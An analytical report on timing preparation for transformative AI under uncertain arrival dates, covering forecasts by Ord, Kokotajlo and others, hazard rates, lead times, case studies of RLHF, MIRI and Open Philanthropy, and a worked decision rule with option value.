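# When to prepare for transformative AI under uncertain arrival dates

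## What decision is being timed, and how uncertain is the arrival date?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasts of when it will arrive range from within a year or two to several decades from now. Funders, researchers, governments and developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) already put money, labour and political effort into making its arrival go better. This report calls all such work preparation, whether it is safety research, better security for data centres or the drafting of a law.

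Most preparation becomes useful only some time after resources are committed to it. That delay is the lead time, and the decision is when to commit the resources. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so planners can't choose a start date by counting back from the arrival date by the lead time, as they would in ordinary scheduling.

The comparison with the industrial revolution leaves the threshold vague. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord sets it at civilisational change. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses this point because the upheaval would probably disrupt any plan that comes to fruition afterwards. Many forecasts are about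 a related idea, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most mental work.

### Lead times, and two ways to miss

Some of the resources become usable much faster than others. The figures are rough, and those for money and security are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

- Research labour takes from a few months to about five years. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, placed four researchers inside the developer Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Those four already knew their trade. Training new people takes about as long as a PhD.
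- Money takes months to grant, but it does nothing until somebody turns it into one of the other items, so in practice it inherits their lead times.
- Institutions take five to ten years. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord did not know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.
- Security takes from one year to several. In April 2025 a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the leading developer could by mid-2026 withstand criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. In August 2026 the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had probably not got that far, though perhaps they were closer if one looks only at the protection of the models themselves.
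- Law takes three years or more. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, the Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties start later still.

A commitment to prepare can go wrong in two ways. The preparation may be finished but obsolete or wasted when transformative AI arrives, because it suited methods, companies or governments that no longer exist. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years ago. Or transformative AI may arrive before the preparation is finished. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge both dangers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND. They concede that many of the investments they discuss would mature too late to be useful on the shortest credible timelines. Their advice for people who think AGI needs a new scientific paradigm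 and will arrive in the 2050s or later includes avoiding "overpreparation costs".

If work starts at date *s* and has lead time *L*, the chance of the second error, that the work is unfinished at arrival, is the probability that arrival comes before *s* + *L*. To calculate this, a planner needs a forecaster's probabilities for the whole range of dates.

### Reading a timeline distribution

A timeline distribution is the probabilities a forecaster assigns to the possible arrival dates. Its mode is the most likely year. Its median is the date by which the forecaster gives arrival a 50% chance. The 80% interval leaves out the earliest 10% of the probability and the latest 10%, so the forecaster sees a 20% chance that the true date lies outside it.

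Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, is known for very short timelines, but the forecast of his that Ord reproduces is very wide. For AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", its mode is 2028, its median is 2030, and its 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by 2028, so anyone who plans as if he had predicted that year has misunderstood him.

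Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term, with 28% on the current term (ending in January 2029), 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that, and 24% on all later terms together. A planner who prepares only for the next term, the most likely one, has a 65% chance of being wrong. There is a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives too early for the plan, and a 37% chance that it arrives after January 2033, when there would be other officials and perhaps other leading companies. Ord objects that such a plan gives up both the chance to hedge against early arrival and the chance to exploit a late one.

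It is more useful to compare preparations across all the possible arrival dates. A preparation that is ready in January 2029 has a 72% chance of being in time for transformative AI, and one that is ready in January 2033 has a 37% chance. Assuming each is worth having only when it is in time, the slower one is still the better choice if it would do at least about twice as much good.

The same figures yield a hazard rate, the chance of arrival in the coming year given that it has not happened yet. If transformative AI has not arrived by January 2029, the first 28% is ruled out and 72% remains, so the chance of arrival in the new term is 35/72, or 49%. If it does not arrive in that term either, the chance for the following one is 13/37, or 35%. Spread evenly over the years of each term, the hazard rate is roughly 11% a year in the current term, 15% in the next and 10% in the one after. On these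 numbers, a few quiet years would be no reason to relax, because the yearly chance of arrival rises before it falls.

Ord's own distribution has a similar shape but stretches much further. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years. That implies a hazard rate of 3 to 4% a year for the first three years, about 6% from then until 2038, and under 2% afterwards.

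The gap between Ord's and Kokotajlo's forecasts matters most for slow projects. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from first plan to real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Kokotajlo's median is only four years away, so on his distribution the same book would more likely than not have its effect too late.

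### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Kokotajlo has since updated his forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, he, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a developer would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo had earlier given essentially the same milestone a 27% chance by 2028. The split by presidential term therefore no longer describes his opinion, though the reasoning applies to any wide distribution.

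Other forecasters are predicting different events, and definitions alone can shift a date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts, has separate criteria for a weaker and a stronger kind of AGI. Ord reproduces a graph in which the average forecast wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone score the AGI 2027 forecast?"), compares the AI Futures Project with an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, and with the *State of AI Report*, an investor's annual review. The review's prediction is "AGI 2027" with no definition attached, so it is hard to see how anyone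 will score it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, does define AGI, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, if nobody deliberately slows development | 2027 |
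| Hassabis, in The Free Press Journal | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Ord, for Forethought | 2026 | Able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, in Lee | April–May 2026 | Better than the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

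How seriously to take 2027 depends largely on the METR report, which Lifland and colleagues name as the biggest single reason they moved their forecasts. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months ago, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast put the probability of a speed-up as large as the one the project now infers at under 4%. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the report, if taken at face value, is a strong reason to expect earlier arrival. Outsiders can do little but take it at face value because, as Mother Jones reported, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

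*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, presents contrary evidence based on figures from inside OpenAI and Google. It uses little or nothing from Anthropic, which has not published comparable data. Naam finds that the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or the usual extrapolations would predict. Both findings could be true if Anthropic has pulled ahead, or if progress is faster on well-specified tests than on messy work.

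Banks expect a fairly ordinary 2027. Their outlooks, collected in The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026), forecast US growth of 1.9 to 2.5%, and Goldman Sachs's chief US economist does not expect AI to displace workers faster until at least 2028. These forecasts are weak evidence about what a developer might build by next December, since a system that appears late in the year would barely affect that year's output. They are more relevant to Ord's threshold, which concerns the wider world.

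The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that AI Futures' forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and that the group had not made this clear before. A funder or ministry needs a date that allows for the possibility that governments or developers slow development, and that date can only be the same or later.

### Revisions in both directions

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later, then earlier. A few years ago, his median was 2027 for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. By the time *AI 2027* came out, his median had slipped to 2028, though 2027 was still his mode. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) explained this distinction, but many readers missed it. At the start of 2026, he expected an Automated Coder in late 2029. This is a less demanding milestone, reached when an AI developer would rather lose its human software engineers than its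 AI coding tools. Three months later, he had moved that date up to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August update moved his dates slightly earlier, and the November update moved his date for the more demanding remote-jobs milestone to 2027.

These dates are for different milestones, so they do not form a single series. But his Automated Coder median alone moved by more than a year in one quarter, and a PhD or a new institution takes five years. Anyone who redesigned such slow projects around each new median would never finish them.

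Most other revisions have been towards earlier dates. Hassabis said five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and 2028 or 2029 in October, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Other outlets give different figures for his earlier estimates. He has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to get governments and the public to take the subject seriously, so his dates are not purely forecasts. The researchers' median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the result of a survey one year before.

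People who expected fast AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public were too slow by the most, AI experts were too slow by less, and company leaders were slightly too fast. This gives some reason to distrust the most distant arrival dates, but much less reason to trust any particular early date. Skill on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to forecasting AGI, and Sarma and colleagues note that nobody can yet check an AGI forecast against the event.

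Waiting will not necessarily narrow the range either. An author at the AI Futures Project, replying to a reader, expected another year of data to reduce the uncertainty on average, but thought it could grow if arrival came to look later, because the probability would then spread over more distant years. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He therefore rejects both plans that need more time than that and plans with no fallback if none arrives in 2027.

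## What is lost by preparing too early, and what by preparing too late?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord asked whether an hour of work does more good now or later. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. He thought the answer depends on the kind of work, and he described five effects that change the value of an hour's work depending on when it is done.

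### Ord's five effects

Nearsightedness is the only one of the five that favours waiting. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to know what form it will take, how likely it is or how best to tackle it. Ord imagines someone who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may later find that AI was not the largest risk, that self-improvement was not the critical part of AI, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. In each case she would have achieved more by starting later, with better information.

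Course setting is more useful early, because an organisation that is heading the wrong way wastes less effort if it turns sooner. According to its 2024 strategy update, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, was founded in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, decided on closer study that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe. It had spent about three years on the wrong goal, and could have spent twenty if the mistake had been noticed later.

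Ord uses "self-improvement" to mean any lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. It also favours an early start, which leaves more years to use the gain. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, provides an example from AI safety in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It recently changed its rules so that a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. If it had made this change years ago, every grant since would have benefited.

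Growth, which means using labour now to obtain more labour later, also favours an early start. Ord thinks that an extra hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred later hours, until the people easiest to interest have joined. MATS, an AI safety mentorship programme, trains more than 100 aspiring researchers a year (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*), and some of them can later train others. Ord adds that if a movement grows too fast, its values may change or it may collapse.

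The last effect, serial depth, arises when work comes in stages that must be done in order, however many people are working on it. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. Similarly, somebody must develop a new theory of how to make AI safe before engineers can build systems on it, and developers will adopt those systems only once they work. This favours starting early, but Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

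He concluded that most direct research on particular risks should wait, and that the next decade should go mainly to course setting, self-improvement and growth. He also favoured building money and influence, which people can later use for whatever the final steps turn out to be. He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times as much value. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, gives the subject academic standing, or keeps a young movement from becoming too abstract to last.

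### After the decade he planned for

In 2014, Ord used a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent AI researchers. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038. The milestones differ somewhat, but the expected date has barely moved, while the wait has shrunk from about 26 years to 12. Ord's 2014 reasoning implies that the balance should now have shifted far towards direct research, and even further for anyone who expects transformative AI within a few years.

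His advice to invest in people looks good in hindsight. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own main limit is staff time. More recruiting and training in the 2010s would probably have eased both shortages.

Ord's use of the survey looks weaker. He took the medians to mean that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away, but a median of 2040 leaves half the probability before 2040. A field that had followed the plan closely would have had little direct research to draw on if transformative AI had arrived in 2022. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord no longer relies on a median. He also gives weight to the idea, missing from his 2014 argument, that direct work is more valuable now because AI safety and governance are probably more neglected than they will be later. He thinks that in some cases this matters more than the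 chance that the work will finish too late.

He still recommends slow projects such as founding a research field, and thinks people who work on transformative AI underrate anything that needs five years or more. This is consistent with his forecast. If the hazard rate stays constant after 2038, nearly 40% of his probability lies more than 26 years ahead, and 26 years is how far away the survey's median was in 2014.

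### The costs of starting early

The most familiar drawback of preparing too early is depreciation, which means that preparations lose value over time. A later section covers how quickly this happens. Part of the loss is easy to miss because the early work may still be correct, but if later researchers could have done it in a tenth of the time with better tools, most of the early effort was wasted.

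Money spent early also earns no return. Ord assumed a return of a few percent a year after inflation. At 3%, $1 million invested from 2014 to 2038 would grow to about $2 million, so spending it in 2014 on work nobody needs before 2038 buys about half as much as waiting would. Over two years the gain is only 6%, so a funder who expects transformative AI soon loses little return by spending now.

An early start can also commit people to the wrong design. In the essay for Forethought, Ord gives the example of the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. By 2035 they may have backfired, because China would have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. He says the White House considered this danger when drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. If he is right, the same policy could help the United States if transformative AI arrives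 in 2028 and harm it if it arrives in 2035. That is worse than depreciation, which can at most make a preparation worthless.

Preparation can also provoke political opposition. Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, thinks the original version of a California AI bill provoked at least some of the influential people who now oppose safety regulation. He had not expected so much opposition, and he wonders whether safety advocates overstepped in ways they could have avoided.

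Preparing too early can also damage credibility. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that the predicted event has not happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a sharp prediction. If the public came to see the whole subject as discredited, people who never named a year would lose credibility too. Claims about things other than dates also carry this risk. One reader of MIRI's 2024 update feared that if MIRI staked everything on the message that making AI safe is very hard, a few years of apparent progress would destroy its standing to say anything else.

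### The costs of starting late

Money can pay for more people to work at once, but some steps still take months. Coefficient Giving says organisations need calendar time to hire, expand and plan, so it values money received today above the same money in two years.

Some ideas also take years to occur to anyone. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord gives an example from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bombers, and each needed proof that the other had done so. Eventually somebody suggested sawing the aircraft in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see the pieces. Ord thinks people find such solutions only after working on a problem for a long time. He says many of the people who now call an AI treaty unverifiable have thought about the problem for less than a day.

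Political opportunities can close before a late starter is ready. After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, politicians became far more willing to discuss extinction risk from AI. MIRI had not predicted this much interest and began to build up its public outreach only afterwards. By 2024, as Berger describes, interest in AI safety policy had weakened. California's governor vetoed an AI bill, and a much-discussed series of US Senate forums led to no meaningful legislation that year. In early 2025, France sidelined safety at a summit that had grown out of earlier meetings on AI safety. An organisation that began in early 2023 and needed two years to hire staff and draft proposals would have been ready only after most of the interest had gone.

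This supports having proposals and people ready, but it less clearly supports pushing legislation early. Policy windows can also reopen. Ord suggested to Wiblin that mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters.

Those who start late also have trouble hiring, because too few people were trained in time. In 2024 Open Philanthropy looked outside the organization for a senior person with extensive technical AI safety experience to take over its grants in that field. The search failed, and the job went to Peter Favaloro.

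Preparing too late also leaves governments reliant on blunt emergency measures. In the essay for Forethought, Ord warns that governments that wait until the uncertainty is resolved will have time for little except knee-jerk responses. Even some drastic measures need preparation. MIRI wants governments to build what it calls an off switch, the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous AI project or halt the whole field, so that the option exists if they later decide to use it. A government that first seeks these powers during an emergency may have no reliable way to stop either.

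### Two research programmes from 2017

In 2017, Paul Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. It is a form of what is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two attempts by an AI system, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training rewards the system for attempts that the second model rates highly. The researchers first tried this on simulated robots and video games. Five years later, OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, a very different kind of system. The research was still useful because the method needs little more than outputs that people can compare.

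Whether early RLHF research made the world safer is disputed. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stands behind his decision to work on it from 2017 to 2020, arguing that RLHF matters little to the commercial value of AI because simpler imitation of human examples works nearly as well. A critic in the comments replies that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3, and guesses that ChatGPT advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. If that is even roughly right, the research kept its value but also shortened the time available for every other preparation.

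Another participant in the same discussion thinks the team behind ChatGPT would probably have developed RLHF, or something equally good, without the safety researchers. That weakens the charge that their work did harm, but it also weakens the case for having started early, since Ord described work that others would have done anyway as one form of waste. The participant also notes that most of the follow-up research did not work well on GPT-3. Perhaps the original idea was timely and many of its extensions were premature.

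MIRI began a very different programme in the same year. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* explains that senior staff had just concluded that AGI would probably arrive sooner than they had thought. They set out to find foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which almost all modern AI systems learn. By December 2020, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, thought the project had "largely failed", according to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some staff left, and others turned to new experiments or tried to rescue parts of the work.

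This early line of safety research did not keep its value, though that is MIRI's own judgment and much of the work was never public. It also shows that one project can suffer from both starting too early and starting too late. MIRI had committed to a design far from the one the industry was building, but Soares also lost hope because the work was moving too slowly for the time he thought was left.

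MIRI's older research is harder to judge. From 2013 its main subject was Agent Foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with the Agent Foundations team after turning to policy. A reader objected that the benefit of a pause in AI development, which MIRI now advocates, depends on what people do with the extra time. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. This research will probably have been of little use if transformative AI arrives in 2027, but it could still prove useful if there are decades left or if governments halt development.

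RLHF and MIRI's programme both date from 2017, so their starting dates can't explain why they fared so differently. Researchers could test RLHF on the systems they had and then apply it to whatever developers built next, whereas MIRI's programme would have helped only if developers had changed how they build AI. These cases support Ord's preference for early work that people can adapt to several possible futures, but two cases can't establish a rule, and RLHF is famous partly because it succeeded.

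### Coefficient Giving's delay

Coefficient Giving delayed even though it knew the subject. Then called Open Philanthropy, it began funding AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists did. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. But in 2024 it committed only about $50 million to technical safety research, and Berger wrote in March 2025 that this had been "too slow".

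His two main reasons were that Open Philanthropy had difficulty hiring qualified senior people and that the results of its earlier technical grants had disappointed it. It was then too slow to notice that progress in AI was making such research more productive. Researchers had begun to find suggestive evidence of long-predicted dangers in real systems, and could increasingly test countermeasures against them. He also thinks Open Philanthropy was probably too slow to hire dedicated staff for information security. It had recognised the importance of information security early, but nobody in the organisation was clearly responsible for it.

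The disappointment with the earlier grants may help explain how preparing too early can lead to preparing too late. Perhaps some of those grants were premature, as Ord's point about nearsightedness would predict. If so, Open Philanthropy reasonably learned from them to spend little, but kept doing so after conditions had changed. Spending little could have been right at first, and the error would be not checking often enough whether the reason for it still applied.

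In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Open Philanthropy repeated that it was catching up and said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making independent grants during the delay.

Coefficient Giving has since been catching up fast. It committed $168 million across technical safety, security and the training of new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. It approved $10 million for a new institute, intended to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. A rich funder can therefore raise its spending quickly after a late start, but it has less control over how soon the new organisations find staff and produce results. None of these accounts includes an estimate of what was lost through the delay,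 and Berger cautioned in 2025 that it remained to be seen how the expansion would turn out.

### Who bears which loss

Suppose a planner is considering a preparation that would be ready almost at once but worthless after five years. Like Ord, the planner gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving in that time. Preparing would then have a four in five chance of being wasted effort, while not preparing would have a one in five chance of leaving the planner caught unready. Preparing therefore makes sense only if being caught unready would be more than four times as bad as wasting the effort. If the chance of arrival were one in two, being caught unready would only have to be worse than wasting the effort.

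For society as a whole, being unprepared probably does far more harm than preparing too early. People can usually try again after a failed research programme, despite the lost money and years, but they may not get a second chance once transformative AI has arrived. This argument applies only to preparations that would have helped, and it is weaker where the effects of preparing too early are hard to reverse, such as a rival's new chip industry or a lost reputation. A commenter on Ord's essay for Forethought thinks that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if it arrives early. If so, preparing too early is often less wasteful than it looks.

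Individuals face a different trade-off, because a failed five-year project takes up a large part of a career. Ord told Wiblin that a five-year project could still be the best choice even if the risk of finishing too late halved its value, provided it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternatives. He thinks people dread feeling like a "chump" when events overtake their work, although that feeling does not show that they chose badly. He would prefer the safety community as a whole to prepare for every plausible date, so that each person can specialise in one.

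A large funder can back many projects, and one wasted grant is a small part of its budget. MIRI had less room for error because the programme that failed was its main focus. But a large funder's delays slow much of the field. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2025 that philanthropic funding for AI safety was concentrated in itself and its main backer.

Ord thinks governments do too little to guard against early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may be betting on it too heavily. Their differing incentives are consistent with this view. A minister who prepares too early must defend the expense to voters who have seen no danger, and may have left office before anyone can tell whether the money was wasted. Advocates feel deadline pressure every day, but if they are wrong about the date, they lose the credibility their influence depends on. Developers pay for their own precautions,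 but strangers would bear much of the harm if a developer were unready.

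## When should a project begin, and when is it worth waiting to learn more?

A planner with rough estimates of a project's cost, lead time and usefulness can use the losses from early and late preparation to derive a rule for when to start. The rule derived here is illustrative and does not come from the literature. It first assumes that a planner who waits learns only whether transformative AI has arrived, then allows for learning more.

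### A starting rule for one project

Suppose a project costs C and takes L years. It is worth B if AI arrives just as the work is finished, and its value then decays at rate d a year. Unspent money grows at rate r, and the hazard rate, h, is constant. B and C are both sums of money, so the planner has to put a monetary value on being prepared.

The chance that the project is finished before AI arrives is e^(−hL). From then on its value decays, and on average a fraction h/(h+d) of it is left at arrival. Multiplying B by both gives the project's expected value, V, and the project is worth doing now if V exceeds its cost:

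V = B·h·e^(−hL)/(h+d) > C

A project can pass this test and still be worth postponing. Each year of delay reduces V by about a fraction h, because arrival then has to come a year later for the project to be in time. In return, the planner earns rC on the unspent money and has a chance h of never spending it, because AI arrives first. Starting now therefore beats waiting if hV exceeds C(r+h), or in full:

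B·h²·e^(−hL)/(h+d) > C(r+h)

The B needed to pass this second test is always 1 + r/h times the B needed to pass the first. The table shows results for a three-year project that loses 10% of its value a year, with a 7% return on unspent money.

| Hazard rate | Chance of being in time | Average share of value left at arrival | Worth doing now if B exceeds | Worth starting at once if B exceeds | Best start if B = 10C |
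|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 50% | 2.7C | 4.6C | Now |
| 3% | 91% | 23% | 4.7C | 15.8C | After about 6.5 years |

At a hazard rate of 3% a year, the risk of finishing too late is small. Decay causes a larger loss, because the average wait for AI is 33 years. If B is 10C, the planner does better to invest the money for about 6.5 years, by which time it has grown by 58%, and then begin the project if AI has not arrived.

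The 6.5-year delay depends heavily on the assumed return. At the 3% annual return from the previous section's example, the threshold for starting at once is B = 9.5C, so a project worth 10C should begin now even at the lower hazard rate. The rule also assumes that money still unspent when transformative AI arrives keeps its value. If that money would be worthless by then, the best delay at a 7% return falls from 6.5 years to about 2.5.

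Even when waiting is best, it adds little net benefit. At the 3% hazard rate and the 7% return, a project worth 10C yields a net benefit of 1.11C if it starts now and 1.21C if it starts after 6.5 years. If the hazard rate is actually 10%, waiting that long reduces the net benefit from 2.70C to 1.60C. Waiting by mistake therefore loses about ten times as much net benefit as starting now by mistake. A planner who is unsure which rate is right should start now if the 10% rate has more than about a 15% chance of being right.

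This asymmetry mostly disappears for weaker projects. If B is only 5C, starting by mistake costs 0.4C and waiting by mistake costs 0.6C.

A very high hazard rate makes a three-year project less attractive. V is greatest at a hazard rate of about 14%. A rate of 50% means a chance of about 39% that AI arrives within a year, because the formula applies the rate continuously. At that rate, the project has only a 22% chance of being in time, and B must exceed 5.4C for it to be worth doing at all. B needs to be only 14% above that threshold for the project to be worth starting at once. Postponement is therefore rarely sensible at such rates, and the choice is between starting now and dropping the project for a faster one.

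### When the hazard rate rises

A constant hazard rate is convenient but unrealistic. If the rate changes over time, the planner has to look at three separate stretches of the future, and the test for starting now becomes:

B·f(L) − d·V > C(r+h)

Here f(L) is the yearly chance, as seen from today, that AI arrives just when the project would be finished. A short delay means missing those arrivals, but it also leaves the work fresher for every later one, so the planner subtracts d·V. On the right-hand side, h is today's hazard rate, which affects only the chance of saving the money.

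Suppose the hazard rate is 3% for the next five years and 10% after that, and B is again 10C. The best plan is to finish just as the rate rises, so a three-year project should begin in two years, a one-year project in four, and a five-year project now. For the three-year project, waiting two years raises the net benefit from 3.0C to 3.5C.

That plan leaves no time for delays. If the project has an even chance of taking five years instead of three, the expected loss from finishing late outweighs the gain from more up-to-date work, and the planner should start now after all. Overruns are common enough in research and lawmaking that few planners should aim to finish exactly on time.

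Today's hazard rate can be misleading on its own. In Ord's forecast, the rate is low for the first three years, as in the case where the planner should wait, but it rises just as a three-year project begun today would be ready. With a rate of 3.5% for those three years, 6% from then until 2038 and 2% afterwards, the project is worth starting at once if B exceeds about 4.3C.

The same reasoning applies to a pause in AI development, because the safety knowledge gained during a pause also loses value. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the value of a short pause as depending on the hazard still ahead, weighted by how much of that knowledge would survive until the hazard occurs.

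### The option to wait

So far the planner has learned nothing from waiting. Economists have studied how decisions change when waiting brings new information, beginning with decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, considered irreversible decisions. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a tract of land that its owner can develop now or in a second period. Development is permanent, and the owner will learn only in the second period whether the land would have been worth more undeveloped.

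An owner who develops now gives up the chance to pick the better use once the facts are known. Option value is the expected value of making the best choice after learning the facts minus the expected value of making the best choice beforehand, or E[max] − max[E]. It can never be negative, because an owner who learns the facts can always ignore them.

Dixit and Pindyck study the timing of business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm can build a factory now, or wait a period to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. This opportunity resembles a call option on a share, which gives its holder the right to buy later at a fixed price. Fisher proves that this option value is mathematically the same as the one in his work with Arrow. He concludes that the option to postpone and the information gained by waiting have value only together, since the firm must still be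 free to act on what it learns.

The option to wait can be worth a lot. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) showed that the rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" ignores this value, and found in simulations that the omission could be significant.

Suppose an AI safety project costs $100 million. It is worth $300 million if developers keep their present methods and nothing if they switch, and both are equally likely. Committing now has an expected net benefit of $50 million. If the planner could first find out which methods developers will use, it would fund the project only if they kept their present ones, and the expected net benefit would rise to $100 million. The option to wait is therefore worth $50 million.

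The land example, however, has no deadline like the arrival of AI. If there is a 10% chance that AI arrives during a year's wait, the $100 million falls to $90 million. That is still much better than committing now, but it assumes that the news is certain to come within the year. If the news might not come, then with these numbers waiting is better than committing now only when the chance of getting the news exceeds h/(1−h), where h is the chance that AI arrives during the wait. That threshold is 11% when h is 10% and 67% when h is 40%. When h is 50% or more, waiting is never better, even if the news is certain to come.

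Irreversibility can also favour acting. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives three conditions for this kind of option value in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis: uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more. All three can hold when the irreversible event is the arrival of AI itself. A government that builds the off switch MIRI wants can leave it unused, but a government without one may not get a chance to build it later. Option value therefore favours preparing in this case, though it favours waiting when preparation itself is hard to reverse, as Ord fears of the American chip controls.

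### Will the news come in time?

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that there is a strong chance nobody will know when such AI will arrive until it is too late for governments to respond. When the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first test was six years away.

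If this is right, there is no case for waiting to learn the date, because the chance of getting the news is close to zero. In the example above, any risk of arrival then makes it better to commit now than to wait. Sarma and colleagues warn more cautiously that the uncertainty may not resolve before governments have to make consequential decisions.

Years without transformative AI won't settle the matter either. A planner who starts out thinking a 3% hazard rate and a 10% hazard rate equally likely should still give the higher rate a 41% chance after five such years. It would take about 24 years for that chance to fall to 15%, the level below which postponing the strong project in the earlier example makes sense. Evidence from inside the AI companies can change beliefs much faster, as METR's report did in November, but it can change them in either direction.

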